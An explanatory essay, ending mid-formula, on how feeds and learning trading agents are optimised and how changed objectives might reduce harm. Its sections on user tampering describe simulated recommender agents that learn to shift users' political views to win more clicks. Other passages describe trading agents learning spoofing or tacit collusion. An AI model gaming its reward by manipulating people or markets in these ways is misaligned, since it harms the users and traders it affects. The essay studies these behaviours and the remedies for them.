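# Changing the objectives of recommender and trading systems to reduce social harm

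## What recommenders and trading systems are told to maximise

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a particular person, such as social media posts, videos, films or news stories. An automated trading system is software that places and withdraws orders to buy and sell in a financial market. Engineers build both in much the same way. They choose a number that stands for success, called the objective, and the software picks whatever it calculates will make that number largest. For a social feed, the objective is mostly a prediction of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. For a trading system, it is usually profit adjusted for risk.

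Critics want to change these objectives, which they blame for social harms ranging from political hostility to market manipulation. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) argues that platforms that rank mainly by engagement leave much potential unused, and that other signals could benefit both the companies and society. For markets, the equivalent proposal is to change the score from which a trading program learns, so that misleading other traders no longer raises the score. Whether either proposal would work depends partly on how the systems operate, which is simpler than their size suggests.

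### How a feed gets its order

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description the company updated in June 2026, sets out four steps for ranking posts. The system gathers posts shared by a person's friends, groups and followed Pages, leaving out any that Meta has flagged for breaking its standards. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Further models predict how the person will react to each post, such as whether they will scroll past it or click through to an outside website, and how long they will stay there. The system then turns the predictions into a relevance score for each post and ranks the posts by score.

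Other platforms work in nearly the same way. LinkedIn's ranking model, which Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe, predicts the likelihood of each of several actions, and a set of weights combines the predictions into one figure. The code that X has published for its "For You" feed covers fifteen possible reactions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which simulates X's ranker, writes the sum as

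S = Σ wₖ pₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k and wₖ is the weight the platform gives to that reaction. S is the ranking score.

Suppose a recommender scores posts by counting a like as 1 and a reply as w, each multiplied by its predicted probability. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.01w. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.03w. If a reply is worth the same as a like, A ranks first by 0.11 to 0.07. The two tie when w is 3, and B ranks first when w is higher. At w = 5, B leads by 0.19 to 0.15. Raising the weight on replies therefore moves the post that people are more likely to argue under to the top, even though the predictions haven't changed.

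X's weights are well past that threshold. In August 2026 they were 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, according to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. Weights can also be negative. A predicted report had a weight of −234, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would take 0.234 points from post B, more than the 0.17 it earns from likes and replies together. These figures go out of date quickly because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out about an earlier version of the formula.

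The weights are set separately from the predictions. LinkedIn trains its model on records of what members did with posts they saw, penalising wrong predictions. Better data and bigger models make the predictions more accurate, but they don't determine how much a reply should count compared with a like. Platforms would often like to use the weights that keep the most people coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed way to estimate them. Experiments must be so large and so long that a company can try only a few combinations, and in data from ordinary use, the effect of the feed is hard to separate from differences between users. Choosing the weights therefore takes a good deal of judgement, and someone who wants a different objective would usually start by changing them.

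"Engagement ranking" is also a simplification, because a full ranking formula often has hundreds of other terms. X lowers the score of an author who would otherwise appear repeatedly. Meta asks some users whether a post was "worth your time", predicts the answer for other posts, and includes that prediction in the ranking formula. Meta's video tab is closer to ranking by engagement alone. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes an order based on which videos a person is most likely to engage with.

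### How a trading agent learns

Many trading programs follow fixed instructions, but the ones that raise the hardest questions about objectives learn by trial and error. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the program that learns is called an agent. Market making is a useful example. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell the same security, at a slightly lower price for buying (the bid) than for selling (the ask), and earns the difference (the spread). Other traders benefit because they can trade immediately.

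Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this job in a simulated stock market. The standard framework, a Markov decision process, has four parts. The state is the situation the agent faces, such as recent prices and the number of shares it holds. The action is what it does next, such as posting a bid and an ask at certain prices or selling off some shares. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward function returns a number after each step, and that number is the agent's only information about whether it has done well. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

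J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over everything that might happen, and R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A dollar ten steps away adds 35 cents to the return when γ is 0.9 and 90 cents when γ is 0.99.

One common way to learn is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the return it can expect from each action in each state, and after every step it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

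Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 2, the best next action has an estimated value of 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted value is 2 + 3.6 = 5.6, so the estimate rises from 5 to 5.06. Many thousands of these small corrections produce a policy. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates.

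The designer still has to write the reward. Profit is the obvious candidate, and for a market maker it means the change in cash plus the change in the market value of the shares on hand. But an agent that earns reward for profit alone may pile up shares and do well only as long as the price goes its way. Designers therefore often subtract a penalty for inventory, in its simplest form

reward = profit − λ × shares held

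where λ is a number that the designer picks. Imagine that one set of quotes brings an expected profit of $6 and leaves the agent with 250 shares, while a more cautious set brings $4 and leaves it with 50. The cautious quotes score higher once λ exceeds one cent a share. So λ does for the trading agent what the reply weight does for the feed, and in both cases a small change in a number that a person chose can reverse the software's behaviour.

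The ranking score adds up predicted reactions to a single post, whereas a trading agent's return adds up rewards over a sequence of steps. The agent can therefore learn to take an action that earns nothing now because it improves prices later. This is useful for managing inventory, but spoofing has the same structure, in that a trader places orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. A reward of profit minus inventory penalty has no term for the effect on other traders. The ranking score likewise counts the viewer's likely reactions to a post but not the effect on anyone else.

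### What counts as changing the objective

Cunningham and colleagues separate four things people may mean when they say that a platform "maximises" something. A company has topline goals, such as revenue or daily active users. A team has goals for the next six to twelve months, and it measures progress by comparison with a group of users who do not get the new features. An experiment of a week or two has launch criteria, the figures used to decide whether a change goes live. The fourth is the value function, which is the ranking score itself. In the strict sense, changing a feed's objective means changing its value function, and changing a trading agent's objective means changing its reward function.

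Engineers also monitor metrics that are not part of the ranking formula. LinkedIn's score combines predictions of several actions, including a long pause on a post and a like, comment or share. Its engineers separately track total time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. When Hertel and colleagues introduced a new prediction model, randomised tests showed that time spent rose by 2.10% and the volume of those reactions by 3.52%. A platform could track harassment in the same way, but the feed would not change if the formula stayed the same. The metric starts to affect the feed when a bad reading can stop a launch, because engineers will then discard weights that produce bad readings. It then serves as an objective for choosing the formula's weights, even though the formula does not include it.

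A hard constraint is a limit that a system must keep to, whatever it would gain by exceeding it. With a penalty of one cent a share, a trading agent will still hold 10,000 shares whenever it expects that to bring more than $100 of extra profit. A cap of 1,000 shares rules that out regardless of the expected profit. Feeds have hard constraints too. Before scoring any posts, X removes those from accounts the viewer has blocked, so they can't appear however much engagement they would be predicted to get.

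Content rules govern what may appear and how prominently. Meta removes or demotes posts that it predicts will be objectionable under its standards. Removal leaves the ranking objective unchanged, but demotion lowers a post's score, which makes it harder to distinguish from a change to the objective. X uses separate systems to rank posts and to predict whether they break its rules. In August 2026 it published its ranking code and weights, but Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that it withheld the systems that predict violations. The distinction between rules and objectives matters when measuring effects, because if a platform tightens its spam rules and changes its weights in the same month, a later fall in harmful posts doesn't show which change caused it.

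Market rules come from outside the trading firm and bind every participant. According to Fernández Vicente, regulators set them to keep markets fair and transparent and to limit risk to the whole system. A rule such as a ban on spoofing does not by itself change what a trading agent maximises. If an agent trains in a simulator without fines, the ban will not affect its training unless its designer includes the expected penalty in the reward or blocks the forbidden orders.

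### The harms and the five premises

In social feeds, the worry is that ranking posts by reactions favours provocation, which encourages compulsive use and widens affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that X's feed "mistakes outrage for interest". In news, the worry is that false or shoddy stories draw more reactions than accurate ones and so reach more people. In markets, it is that profit-seeking programs will learn to mislead other traders or to engage in tacit collusion, in which they keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement because undercutting would bring punishment.

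The claim that new objectives would reduce these harms while the systems go on doing their job bundles together five premises.

1. The present objective causes part of the harm.
2. An alternative objective, one that a computer can calculate from the data at hand, reduces it.
3. The system still does its job under the alternative.
4. The gain survives when other people and other systems adapt.
5. Whoever controls the system has reason to make the change.

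Whether engagement ranking causes harm and whether a different objective would reduce it are separate questions. Political hostility might come almost entirely from events outside the platform, yet a feed that favoured posts both sides approve of might still soften it, as a medicine can help without removing the cause of an illness. Engagement ranking might also do real damage while every computable substitute did just as much.

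The third premise is unclear until the system's job is defined. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated that Netflix would lose 4% of its engagement if it went back to an older method of personalisation, and 12% if it simply recommended what was popular. They treat engagement and variety of viewing as proxies for long-term satisfaction and retention, and decline to estimate precisely what recommendations are worth to viewers. If recommenders were judged on engagement alone, any change of objective that lowered it would count as making the recommender worse, even if viewers preferred the result. A market maker's job also has two parts, making money for its owner and making it easy for other people to trade.

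The fourth premise is easy to neglect because a short test can hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, but outside the test people respond. Business Today presented X's weights as advice for anyone who wants more visibility, and X said it keeps its rule-enforcement systems private because of the risk of evasion and spam. Trading agents face rivals who change their strategies, so a policy that is harmless against one set of competitors may cause harm against another.

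Cunningham and colleagues judge that there is strong evidence that ranking by engagement increases retention, the rate at which people choose to keep using a service, so platforms have a clear reason to keep doing it. Their workshop also concluded that measures of quality and direct questions to users can raise retention further, so on some platforms the operator's and users' interests may partly overlap. Such an overlap is less likely for a trading firm. When its agent profits by misleading the market, the firm keeps the profit and other traders bear the loss, so without outside pressure the firm has little reason to change the agent's reward.

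## How a measurable objective departs from what people want

Engineers can't directly measure how glad people were to have read a post, so a recommender's objective uses counts of comments and minutes spent as a proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. Comments may be a fair sign of a good post until a feed ranks by them and publishers start writing posts to provoke them.

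Goodhart's law is too imprecise to predict when the damage starts or how bad it gets. Formal models give more precise answers. The right remedy depends on whether an objective omits something people care about, records behaviour they regret, or rewards the system for changing the people themselves.

### What the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. The person is better off with more of any attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine keeps improving its score and eventually gets arbitrarily close to the highest score the resources allow.

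Suppose the true value to a person is √a + √b, where a might be time spent on a feed and b the quality of discussion there. Both start at 4, and their sum can be at most 10, which leaves two spare units. The machine is rewarded only for a, so it increases a by using the spare units first and then taking from b.

| a (the score) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
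| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The score rises throughout. Someone who stopped testing at the second row would correctly find that people were better off, but could not predict the harm in later rows from the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the machine could turn any remaining b into more a. The size of the loss depends on how low that minimum is. Here b can't go below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. Their stronger result, that true value can fall below any given level, requires two further conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and the minimum of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough.

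The paper also applies the model to a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go negative, the recommender ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's own run of the example, true value first rose and later fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the objective covered.

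The result therefore applies to replacements for engagement as much as to engagement itself. A feed that maximised approval from both political sides would sacrifice whatever that approval doesn't measure. But the theorem depends on the strong assumption that optimisation runs to the end. Platforms try a few combinations of weights and stop, so a real feed might be in the second row of the table or the third, and the theorem doesn't determine which. The assumption fits a trading agent better, because the agent can train for a very long time in a simulator.

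One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. With b fixed at 4, the machine stops at a = 6 and the person keeps the gain. Launch criteria do something similar for the few metrics that engineers track, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large set of unlisted attributes.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective so that it always rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. At a = 6 and b = 4, another unit of b is worth more than another unit of a (about 0.25 against 0.20), so the designer should switch to rewarding b. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective. If the machine can waste resources, switching it off at once is the only choice certain to avoid a loss.

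### When people do what they would rather not

The omitted-attribute model assumes that more of the rewarded thing is good in itself, which may not be true of engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest would rather the host took it away. The platform's only goal in their model is to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it can see only how long they stay.

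Each user in the model has two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to the item on the screen. The forward-looking one, "system 2", decides whether to visit at all, and whether to leave whenever the last item failed to hook system 1. Four numbers describe the content and the user's alternatives:

- v is the average value of an item while the user still wants more.
- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
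- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one regardless. The paper's word for this is "moreishness".

Expected welfare S and expected session length T are then

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the items that follow, each of which brings no benefit and leaves the user worse off by W. If S would be negative, the user stays away.

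When v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a user who sees content with no moreishness (p = 0) views 2 items on average and gains 4. Raising p to 0.5 lengthens the average session to 3 items and reduces the gain to 3. At p = 0.8 the user views 6 items and gains nothing. Above that the user quits, and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

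Session length alone isn't enough to detect the problem. Users could average 4 items per session because the content holds their interest (q = 0.75, p = 0), with a welfare gain of 8, or because it is moreish (q = 0.5, p = ⅔), with a gain of 2.

More engagement can also be good for users. Suppose that whatever makes items more moreish also makes them more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + 2p. Welfare then rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, before falling to zero at about 0.88. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when maximising engagement makes users worse off than they could be, the chosen content must either be more moreish than the best content or hold interest for longer while offering less value per item. The second can happen even to users with no impulsive self, for example when they are given a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If nothing on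 offer is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

So the direction of the effect has to be measured, and it may differ between gossip and science videos on the same platform. The paper suggests asking users how they feel about the session they just had, looking for changes that lengthen sessions while fewer people visit, and checking whether users leave as soon as the feed suggests a break. In this model, return visits are better evidence than session length because system 2 decides whether to visit. This supports using retention as an objective, but only if users correctly judge, before they open the app, how the visit will go. The model leaves out habit formation, and someone who opens the app out of habit could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off.

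A trading firm has no such inner conflict, since its owner really does want the profit that the program measures.

### Changing people so that they are easier to please

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by altering its audience until clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. A news feed might cause such a shift by strengthening a reader's existing interests or by driving away readers with unusual ones.

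*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a small simulation to test whether an agent would learn to change users' views to get more clicks. The agent makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The simulation assumes that posts from the opposing side harden people's views, so each right-wing post makes this user more likely to click on left-wing posts later, up to a limit of 75%.

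An agent trained by Q-learning found this opportunity. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode working out their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and got more clicks on the left-wing posts it recommended afterwards. It exploited every type of user except the centrist. In an invented example, 30 left-wing posts at the original click rate of 40% would bring 12 clicks. If showing eight right-wing posts first raised that rate to 75%, those eight would bring 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing posts that followed would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3 clicks.

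Kasirzadeh and Evans define an agent as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend had recommendations not affected later preferences. Nobody can run that comparison on a live platform, because real users can't be made immune to what they read. The simulation shows that a learning agent can discover such a strategy when one exists, but it is not evidence that one exists on any actual feed, because the hardening effect was a deliberately simplified assumption.

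### What the remedies give up

The obvious fix is to give the agent a short horizon. With a discount factor of zero, it gains nothing by shaping a user's future tastes or, in trading, by setting up a later price. But it also has no reason to do useful things that take time, such as introducing a subject that the user will enjoy next month.

Short horizons are also easy to undo by accident. Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point on the next step. Cooperating therefore represents investing in the future, which an agent with a discount factor of zero should never do. Ordinary learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the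 worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the outer loop kept copying them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Even without an outer loop, one form of Q-learning kept cooperating in three runs out of five.

In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made predictions more accurate and shifted the audience faster. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation. A platform would be running a similar outer loop if it chose among short-sighted ranking models by how many users came back months later, whatever discount factor each model used.

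Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, let the recommender optimize over a long horizon but penalize it for changing users' tastes. Their objective adds two terms to engagement. One scores the items a user chose by the tastes that user had at the start. The other scores them by the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which they treat as an approximation to "natural" change. An item that appeals only to tastes the recommender has created scores low on both terms.

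| Recommender (simulated users) | Engagement | Score by initial tastes | Score by "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without the penalty won the most engagement, but with items that its users would have found worthless by their earlier tastes. The short-horizon system shifted tastes in the same direction but less strongly, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon system cut engagement by about 30%, a much larger drop than the paper's "slightly lower" suggests. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained on that sum. Carroll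 and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that real settings may differ.

A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from simulated histories of what users saw and chose. They then used this model in place of the users to train the recommender. The penalised system still scored far higher on the users' true tastes (15.52 against 3.36). The method depends on an assumption about how tastes turn into choices, which could be wrong for real users.

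Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's incentive to change users' preferences instead of penalizing the change. They draw a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows from the agent's action to everything it affects and on to the reward. An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the action, through that variable, to the reward. The designer marks the user's preferences as "delicate" and cuts the chain that runs through them. To do this, the software scores each action by the reward it would bring if the user's preferences were what they would have been under a default action.

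For example, a series of inflammatory videos might bring 10 clicks, 6 of them only because the early videos change the viewer's tastes. A documentary series might bring 7, 1 of them for that reason. Ordinary training favours the inflammatory series by 10 to 7. A path-specific objective excludes the clicks caused by changed tastes, so it favours the documentaries by 6 to 4.

One drawback of the method is that the documentaries get no credit for the interest they awakened. The agent may also still change preferences by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that delicate variables be stable, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to harm them, but they call proving stability an open problem. Experiments can supply the scores only for effects one step ahead, so the designer needs a causal model of the user, and any mistake in that model becomes a mistake in the objective.

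A related proposal is to estimate a user's tastes at the outset and reward the recommender for the engagement this estimate predicts, rather than for the user's actual engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the estimate becomes outdated. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own, the recommender will keep showing them very little of it. Updating the estimate means learning from behaviour that earlier recommendations influenced, which again gives the recommender an incentive to influence users.

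Path-specific objectives also apply to markets. Farquhar and colleagues list the price of an asset as a delicate variable, because deliberately influencing it may be market manipulation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention formally, so that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. By this definition, a trading agent without such a path through the price could still move the price when it bought, but not intentionally. This matters for spoofing, because whether an order is spoofing depends on the trader's intent. But an agent trained to disregard its effect on the price would also overlook how its large orders push the price against it, so it might trade worse.

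### Whose preferences count

All of these remedies for feeds need some standard of what the user wants, and none of the researchers claims to have found one in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking self's preferences are the real ones. That is reasonable for potato chips, but the forward-looking self can be wrong too. A person may resolve to read only serious news and later be glad that the feed also showed jokes. Carroll and colleagues use "preference" for whatever drives a choice at that moment and concede that fixed preferences may not exist.

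If there is no single fact about what someone wants, whether a recommender harmed them depends on whether we go by their tastes before the change, their tastes after it, or the tastes they would have developed without the recommender. Suppose one user discovers jazz through a feed and another discovers conspiracy videos. Each would have rated the new material 0 out of 10 at the start and now rates it 8, so neither their initial tastes nor their present ones distinguish the two cases. The random-recommender standard would distinguish them only if random recommendations happened to lead people to jazz and not to conspiracy videos.

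Whether a change in someone's preferences is learning or harm seems to depend on how it came about. Krueger and colleagues note that people's preferences can change because of good arguments or evidence, and that a designer shouldn't want to prevent this. It may also matter whether the person had a real chance to look elsewhere, or would accept the change if they knew why the software had shown them the material. The scores in these papers don't measure any of these things.

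Some cases are clear without a full theory of which preferences should count. If a person wants a shorter session beforehand, and says both just after it and a month later that they would rather have stopped sooner, the session was too long. Even when nobody can say which changes in taste are bad, there is good reason to remove a system's incentive to cause them, because the system is rewarded whether or not the change is good for the user. This argument is precautionary, though. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

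False beliefs are easier to classify than changed tastes. Spoofing gives other traders a false idea of demand whatever their preferences, so we can object to it without knowing what they really want. An objection to a feed that cultivates a taste for outrage has to include an account of what its users really want.

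## What "less harm at no cost in capability" means and how to test it

"Capability" has at least three meanings here, and a new objective affects each differently. It can mean predictive skill, or how accurately a model forecasts clicks or price movements. It can mean the score on the old objective, such as a feed's ranking score or a trading agent's reward. It can also mean success at the operator's long-run goal, such as retention and revenue for a platform, or risk-adjusted profit over several years, after any fines, for a trading firm.

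Posts A and B from the earlier example show how the three can differ. If the platform lowers the reply weight from 5 to 1, A replaces B at the top. The predictions of likes and replies are exactly as accurate as before, but the top post's score under the old formula drops from 0.19 to 0.15. We can't tell from either fact whether the viewer is more likely to come back next month.

The loss on the old score was unavoidable. A feed that sorts posts by ranking score already has the highest scores at the top, so any other order does worse or, at best, ties. Likewise, if any system is at the maximum of its objective, changing its behaviour will lower its score unless the new behaviour is equally good. So anyone who says that a new objective doesn't reduce capability must mean either that the system wasn't at its maximum or that they are measuring capability in some other way. Both are plausible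 for feeds. Sorting maximises the ranking score, but the weights in that score are partly guesswork, so the feed may be some way from maximum retention.

### Why small changes are cheap

Even a system at its maximum may have little to lose from a small change. Suppose a platform can put a weight w on some signal of quality, and that w = 0 is best for engagement. In this invented example,

engagement = 100 − 50w²

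harm = 20 − 30w

| w | Engagement | Harm | Engagement lost | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.5 | 17 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 92 | 8 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.67 | 77.8 | 0 | 22% | 100% |

Engagement varies smoothly with w and peaks at w = 0, so a small step away from that point lowers it very little. Harm is not flat there, because nobody chose that point to minimise harm. The first step of 0.1 removes 3 units of harm and lowers engagement by half a unit. The step from 0.3 to 0.4 also removes 3 units of harm, but lowers engagement by 3.5 units.

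Every row of the table lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which one goal cannot be improved without worsening another. A platform on the frontier must lose some engagement to reduce harm, but a platform that is not on it may be able to reduce harm without losing any. If engagement instead peaked at w = 0.2, with the formula 100 − 50(w − 0.2)², a platform at w = 0 would have an engagement of 98. It could move to w = 0.4 and remove 60% of the harm while keeping its engagement at 98.

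Some platforms may be in that position. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) conclude that we can't assume every platform is on the frontier, because their alternative rankings increased the time people spent on X. This is evidence that X's ranking did not maximise the time desktop users spent on the platform, though X may have been aiming at something else.

The small-change argument assumes that performance changes smoothly as the system's behavior changes, which may not be true in trading. If the best quote wins the order, a market maker that offers a price one cent worse may lose the whole trade. The argument is also not much use when any amount of the harm is unacceptable. A 15% reduction in spoofing doesn't satisfy a ban on it, so what matters is the loss from removing all of it, which is 22% in the table.

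### Estimating what a recommender contributes

Whether a 0.5% loss of engagement is large depends on how much engagement the recommender adds. Zielnicki and colleagues' estimates for Netflix give some idea of how much. They fitted a model of choice to the viewing of about two million American users over 35 days. In the model, each user picks one title or watches nothing each day. Users are more likely to pick a title if it suits their tastes, which the model infers from past viewing, and if Netflix recommended it.

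Netflix recommends titles to people who might well have watched them anyway, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the recommendation from taste. To do this, they used the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations so that the system can learn. They then put other sets of recommendations into the model and recalculated how often people would watch anything at all.

Engagement fell by 16% when titles were picked at random, so by this estimate 84% of it would remain without any skill in recommending. The 4% drop reported earlier, from returning to an older method of personalisation, represents about a decade of improvement. A new objective that reduced engagement by 1% would therefore undo a quarter of that decade's gain.

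Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a five-week experiment that made some categories of title more prominent and others less so, for eight groups of about a million users each. When a title becomes less prominent, some of its would-be viewers switch to another title and some watch nothing. The model's predictions of where they went correlated at 0.86 with what happened. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest reshuffles. Random recommendations are a much bigger change, and the researchers say their estimates are probably too low because users would come to trust the homepage less.

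### Randomised tests on the platform

Platforms usually test a new objective with an A/B test, randomly giving some users the new version and comparing them with users who keep the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed about such tests at a workshop. Most tests run for between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test captures only about 29% of the final effect.

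Platforms therefore rely on surrogates, short-run measurements that stand in for a long-run outcome. Often the surrogate is the same metric, measured earlier. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with the results at day 63, and the two supported the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, the surrogate identified as few as 65% of the changes that turned out to be worth launching. Agreement can be high despite such misses when most changes do nothing. If 10 changes in 100 are worth launching and a surrogate misses 3 of them but gets everything else right, it agrees with the long-run result 97% of the time.

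A surrogate can also move in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome it stands in for. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes how this could happen on a subscription service. If 80 loyal subscribers each watch an hour more, while 20 who were thinking of cancelling each watch half an hour less, average viewing rises by 0.7 hours, but the only people likely to leave become more likely to.

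The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and overrepresented in published examples because surprising results are more interesting. But they named changes to content quality signals as one of the exceptions, and many proposals for reducing harm involve such changes. When Facebook removed some quality terms from one group's ranking formula, the group's activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Three weeks after YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5%, but by three months it had more than recovered. In both cases, the better-quality feed would have looked worse in a two-week test.

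Some platforms run longer tests by keeping a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for months or years. Sigerson and colleagues call a well-run long-term experiment irreplaceable, but they also list several problems with existing ones. Engineers often keep updating the new version during the test, so the final comparison measures the combined effect of a series of changes. Teams usually stop tests with very large effects early, so the remaining long tests tend to involve smaller effects. Short tests over-represent heavy users and miss anyone who doesn't open the app while the test is running.

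### When one person's treatment affects another

A/B tests assume that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which version other users get. When that assumption fails, which is called interference, a test can show an effect where there is none. Suppose two groups of creators each get 50 views, and a platform tests boosting one group's posts. The boosted group gets 60 views and the other 40, an apparent gain of 20. If the platform then boosts everyone and viewers spend no more time than before, both groups are back to 50. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) traces this bias to treated and untreated items competing for the same exposure.

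Shared data can also cause interference. If two ranking algorithms learn from the same pool of user behaviour, each benefits from the data the other generates, so the test understates the difference between them. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this problem "symbiosis bias". Training each algorithm only on its own users' data would prevent it, but Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, warn that this can be prohibitively expensive on a large platform.

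Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, also show how adaptation by creators can mislead. The quantity a platform wants is

(result of the new policy when everyone has it) − (result of the old policy when everyone has it)

A test on 1% of users instead compares the two policies while creators are still making content to suit the old one. They give the example of a new thumbnail format, which showed no significant benefit in tests but a consistent benefit after launch, possibly because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to fit it. This is weak evidence, because they publish no figures and a comparison before and after launch can pick up the effects of other changes.

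They expect the bias usually to favour the old policy, but with a harm-reducing objective it could easily favour the new one. A feed that rewards calm discussion might lead creators to write calmer posts, and the test would then understate the benefit. Or creators might learn which phrases the software classifies as calm and keep provoking people, and the benefit would then shrink after launch.

Cluster randomisation deals with some of this by assigning whole communities to one version, so that people who interact mostly have the same feed. The cost is statistical. People in a community resemble each other, so each additional member adds less information than a stranger would. The required sample grows by a factor of

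1 + (m − 1)ρ

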